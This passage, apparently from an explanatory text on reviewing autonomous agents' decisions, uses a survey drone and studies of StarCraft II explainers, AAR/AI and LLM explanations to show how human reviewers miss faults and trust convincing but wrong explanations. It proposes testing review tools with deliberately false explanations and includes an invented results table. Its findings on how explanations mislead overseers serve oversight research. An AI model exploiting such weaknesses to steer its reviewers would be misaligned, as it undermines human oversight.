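An explanation has to help people find faults as well as match the replays, and finding faults is surprisingly hard. In a controlled experiment with 65 people, even those who followed a structured procedure missed over three quarters of the known faults. Better displays and a better order of work can help. But a convincing explanation can make reviewers more confident in a wrong conclusion, so anyone who builds a review tool has to test for false confidence too.

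### What to put on the screen

For the survey drone's flight, the main display would be a replay that runs the camera video, a map and the log from one clock, so that jumping to 31 min 7.4 s moves all three to that moment. Gu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a similar tool, called After-Action Explanation. It plays the human player's view of a Minecraft game next to the AI agent's, with one play bar and a mark at each decision point. A user can pause the replay and ask GPT-4, through a chat window, what the agent was doing at that moment. GPT-4 receives the event log, a description of the mission and the time on the play bar.

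But GPT-4 doesn't receive the video. If the drone's camera showed nets on B's deck and no log entry mentioned them, a reviewer couldn't use a chat window like this to confirm that B was a fishing boat. Gu and colleagues hadn't tested the tool with users, but they proposed an experiment in which people would build a house with the agent three times, with or without the tool between rounds, while the agent made random errors in perception, decisions or actions.

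The map should show both where the drone's software placed each vessel and, if another source such as the patrol boat recorded it, where the vessel really was. Otherwise a reviewer may blame the drone for ignoring something it never detected. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, which explains the flights of simulated drones delivering supplies in mountains. Its "what" explanations compare what two drones do on a mission, and its "why" explanations relate the difference to what each drone is good at, which the developers established with counterfactual experiments. Its "where" explanations highlight risks on a map. For the survey drone, a "where" display could shade the areas with a weak radio link, so the reviewer would quickly see whether turning towards B also took the drone towards better reception.

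A timeline is more useful if it plots a few values as well as events. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, built a tool at Oregon State University for reviewing a learned agent in a game made with StarCraft II. Two AI players send troops along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each makes a decision every 30 seconds, up to 40 times. The reviewer works at three levels:

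- **The whole game.** Charts show the health of each base, the troops in each lane and the agent's estimated chance of winning with each option.
- **One decision.** The reviewer watches the replay and compares what the agent predicted with what happened.
- **The explanation.** A tree shows the options the agent considered and the future it predicted for each. Most branches stay closed until the reviewer opens them.

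In the researchers' example, an invented user called Jane sees the agent's bottom base start to lose health at decision 13. She goes back to decision 11 and finds that the opponent bought nine marines when the agent had predicted one unit of a different type. At decision 12, the agent still adds troops to the top lane. The tree shows that the agent gave most of its options, in both lanes, a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so it seems to have underestimated the threat. At decision 13, Jane finds two nearly identical purchases whose predicted chances of winning are 98.7% and 0.5%.

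A video of the game couldn't have revealed that last fault, which appears only when the reviewer compares the chosen option with a rejected one. The faults came from a real agent, but Jane was fictional, so the example demonstrates what the tool can show and not how often people would notice it.

There is some evidence that reviewers draw on an explanation more when it includes the agent's predictions. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe a comparison of two displays with 11 people each. Only one display included the future states that the agent predicted. People who saw these predictions made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group.

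The drone's screen could use the same idea. Suppose the planner expected link quality to reach 0.7 within five minutes of the turn, but it stayed at 0.4. That would suggest a fault in the planner's model of radio coverage, whether or not the turn was sensible. The reviewer can make this comparison only for the chosen option, because nobody knows how strong the link would have been if the drone had stayed with A.

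Uncertainty is harder to display well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested several kinds of explanation with 286 people and reported benefits for counterfactual explanations but shortcomings for confidence scores. A reader who sees only a score of 0.71 for vessel B may assume a 71% chance that B is the vessel of interest. It would be better to show how often earlier vessels with similar scores turned out to be of interest. If that was 50 out of 100, the reviewer should treat B as having about an even chance. The screen can show replay results as counts, such as "92 of 100 runs", and it should leave gaps where the log is missing instead of drawing a line across them.

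### The seven steps of After-Action Review for AI

A reviewer with all of this on screen still has to decide what to do first. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Army's after-action review into a procedure for judging software. The table applies it to minute 31.

| Step | Question | The drone at minute 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what was the situation? | A facilitator explains the mission, the screen and the record |
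| 2. Explain the objective | What was the system's objective? | Follow vessel A |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should it do next? | With the replay paused at 31 min 5 s, the reviewer writes "stay with A" |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did it do? | It left A for B |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | The reviewer writes down a reason, then opens the explanation |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would you let it make such decisions for you, and what would you change? | "Only if it reports before leaving" |
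| 7. Learn from the whole review | What went well, what didn't, and what should change? | The reviewer answers after the last decision |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. The Army's review is a discussion meant to spread knowledge through a team, but this version is for one person who has to decide when to rely on an AI system.

The order of the steps is probably the most valuable part of the procedure. The reviewer commits to an expectation before seeing the action, and to a reason before seeing the explanation. Dodge, Anderson and their co-authors say they wanted people to second-guess the agent instead of passively going along with it, although they didn't test the effect of the order separately. The order is also harder to follow after a real mission, because a reviewer who has read the summary already knows that the drone left A. If possible, someone who hasn't read the summary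 should do the review.

### How many faults people found

The main evidence for the procedure comes from *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022). The 65 participants had played real-time strategy games for at least 10 hours but had never taken a class in AI. They all watched the same StarCraft II agent lose a game and saw the same explanations of two of its decisions. The explanations contained 10 known faults in the agent's predictions. In one, the agent predicted two troops from a building that could produce only one per round.

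People marked and described each problem they found in the explanation. They could earn half the credit for the location and half for the description. Recall was measured out of the 10 faults, and precision out of the number of problems each person reported.

| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
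| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the group with the procedure, which added only a few questions, did better on every one of the 10 faults. Its recall was about three times as high as the other group's. Khanna and colleagues say its members were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an average of odds ratios.

It still missed 77% of the faults, under much easier conditions than a real review. The researchers had told all the participants that the agent would lose, chosen two decisions they knew contained faults, and cut the explanations down to the relevant parts. They had also exaggerated some of the faults, because people in early trials rarely found them. A reviewer of the drone's flight would face 36,000 decisions without knowing whether any were faulty.

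Professionals might do better, since the participants had no training in AI. The two-hour sessions probably also left them too little time, and the researchers deliberately didn't define a fault, to avoid influencing people's judgement. The low precision may partly reflect how the researchers counted, since a person who reported the same fault twice got credit only once. Some participants also filed reports to say they had found no problem.

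It isn't clear which part of the procedure helped. Both groups had to predict the agent's next action, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting matters. The group with the procedure also had to say why the agent had acted and what they would change, and had to finish one part of the explanation before moving to the next. They could also label the problems they found. This group spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the improvement, but didn't report a significantly heavier workload.

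Several reviewers should find more faults than one. If each independently had a 23.3% chance of finding any given fault, four reviewers would together find about 65% of the faults (1 − 0.767⁴). In practice they would find fewer, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Reviewers should work alone before comparing notes, or the first person to speak may decide what the others look for.

### Whether explanations teach people to predict the system

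A commander who reads a review wants to know what the drone will do next time. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people make such predictions, and the results are mixed.

The Oregon State group began with a 124-person experiment in which an agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. Each participant saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group that saw neither. Participants' success at predicting the agent's next choice varied widely from one decision to another, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

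COGLE's developers ran a similar test. Users had to decide which of two imperfect drones was better for a mission, and received explanations after deciding. The explanations had only a small effect on users' ability to pick the better drone. Stefik and colleagues think the task was part of the problem, because the outcome depended on complex combinations of terrain, flight decisions and goals. They suggest giving users explanations before a decision, to help them make it.

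That result is discouraging for after-action reviews, since a commander is also supposed to apply lessons from finished missions to the next one. A good review of minute 31 may not be enough for the commander to judge whether the drone suits a different route. It would probably help more to simulate the drone on the new route and show the commander where its plan depends on a strong radio link.

Explanations worked better in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), in which people played a small StarCraft II game with the help of learned agents. Explanations improved both the players' understanding of the agents and the team's performance, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. The researchers had made sure the agents had clear strengths and weaknesses, which may be easier to learn than COGLE's combinations of risks. They also had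 to overcome what they call "impressively wrong mental models", so a reviewer's existing beliefs about the drone may need correcting first.

The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* also reports positive results, from experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. People did better on a resource allocation task with an AI planning agent when they received explanations, and they trusted the agent more. It gives no figures or design details, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The extra trust is an improvement only if people trusted the agent more when it was right and not when it was wrong.

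### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Recent experiments separate those two cases by giving people some wrong advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a mission review. In it, 57 people audited 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drone networks. The software was wrong about 6 of them. One group saw only the software's verdicts, a second had a dashboard with tools such as SHAP and counterfactuals, and a third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

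| | Verdicts only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final judgements that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the chat group did barely better than someone who accepted every verdict, who would have been right 70% of the time. People rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, yet they almost always gave up a correct judgement when the software disagreed. Each group had only 19 people, and the reported significance tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between chat and dashboard is less certain than the overall pattern. The participants had experience with AI but weren't necessarily drone operators.

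Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who couldn't easily check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw different material with the answers. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

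| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not the answer was right. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

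Palod and colleagues' results suggest that one-sided explanations make people accept answers more often, and that arguments on both sides are the better choice. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That conclusion is less safe. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, because they were nearly guessing.

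The drone's screen could apply this by showing the evidence against each explanation. Next to "the drone left because its battery was low", it would show that the drone still went to B in 90 of 100 runs with a fuller battery. This evidence should come from the record or from replays where possible, because a language model told to argue against an explanation can invent doubts as easily as reasons.

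Other experiments found that people follow wrong advice too often. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's choice 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, but not well enough for a safety review.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased people's reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect. Tutors were generally less likely than online participants to follow a wrong suggestion, but the two groups did not differ significantly when written reasoning was the only explanation. An organisation therefore can't assume that experienced reviewers will notice when a well-written explanation supports a wrong suggestion.

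Reviewers of language-model agents also have to interpret the agents' reasoning, and they may misread it even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people reasoning that two models had written while solving simple mathematics problems. People had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. On the questions where at least half of the people agreed, the most popular answer was also usually wrong. (The paper gives its accuracy as 42% in one place and 40% in another.)

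One of the problems was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an instruction the model had written to go step by step, although most readers would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres.

People may still learn something from reasoning text. The test covered only what would change the wording of a single sentence, not what would change the model's answer, and the model could still read the 60 metres in the original question. But a reviewer who traces an agent's decision back through its reasoning, sentence by sentence, is making the kind of judgement that people got wrong here. When the agent can still run, an engineer should delete the sentence that seems decisive and check whether the decision changes.

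### How to test a new review tool

Engineers who build a review tool for the drone should test it with people before anyone relies on it. Comparing the tool with a plain replay isn't enough, because people may do better with the tool and still believe whatever it tells them. The test needs three groups:

1. Replay only, with the video, map, timeline and log.
2. Replay plus the tool's real explanations.
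3. Replay plus the same tool with false explanations for the faulty decisions. Its explanations for the other decisions stay as they were.

All three groups should follow the seven steps, or the test could confuse the benefit of the procedure with that of the tool.

The engineers can plant 12 faults across four simulated flights, with four each in perception, decision and execution. Some of these faults should involve the drone carrying on as before when it should have changed course or behaviour. A fifth flight should have no faults, so that the test also measures false alarms. The reviewers should not know how many faults there are or which flight has none. The faults should be as subtle as real ones, but a small trial beforehand is useful for checking that at least some people can find them.

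After replaying each faulty decision, the engineers can model the false explanations on the faithfulness test's control sentence about the wind. A larger test could also vary how confident the explanations sound, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did with language models' reasoning.

Every reviewer gets 90 minutes. For each fault they report, they state when in the flight it occurred, what caused it and how sure they are, from 0% to 100%. Two people then score each report without knowing which group it came from. Misplaced confidence is the share of wrong reports, including those that name the wrong cause, in which the reviewer was at least 80% sure.

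The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average per reviewer | Replay only | Real explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults located, out of 12 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Causes correctly identified, out of 12 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Minutes per fault located | 29 | 17 | 19 |
| Misplaced confidence | 20% | 24% | 61% |

In this case, the tool helps people locate faults even when its explanations are false, probably because an odd explanation draws attention to the decision. Real explanations also help them identify causes. But the last column shows that reviewers can't recognise false explanations, and that those given one are worse at finding causes than those given none. The tool would therefore be safe to use only with explanations that engineers had already tested for faithfulness. If the engineers had measured only the faults located and the time taken,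 the false explanations would have looked almost as good as the real ones.

The number of reviewers depends on how much people vary. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the standard deviation of recall was 0.160 in one group and 0.105 in the other. With a value of 0.15, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between two groups, or 1.2 faults out of 12, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35 per group,

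or a little over 100 people in total.

Few organisations have that many drone reviewers. They could instead have each person review different flights under all three conditions, which needs fewer people because it compares each person's own results across conditions. The false explanations would have to come last, since anyone who discovers one will be warier afterwards. But reviewers would then have had more practice by the time they saw them, so the test might underestimate how misleading they are. Online volunteers would be easier to recruit, but their results might not apply to the people who will use the tool.

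After the test, the engineers should tell everyone which explanations were false and ask what made them believable. If several people say exact figures convinced them, for example, the engineers could show the replay result next to every figure the tool gives as a reason.
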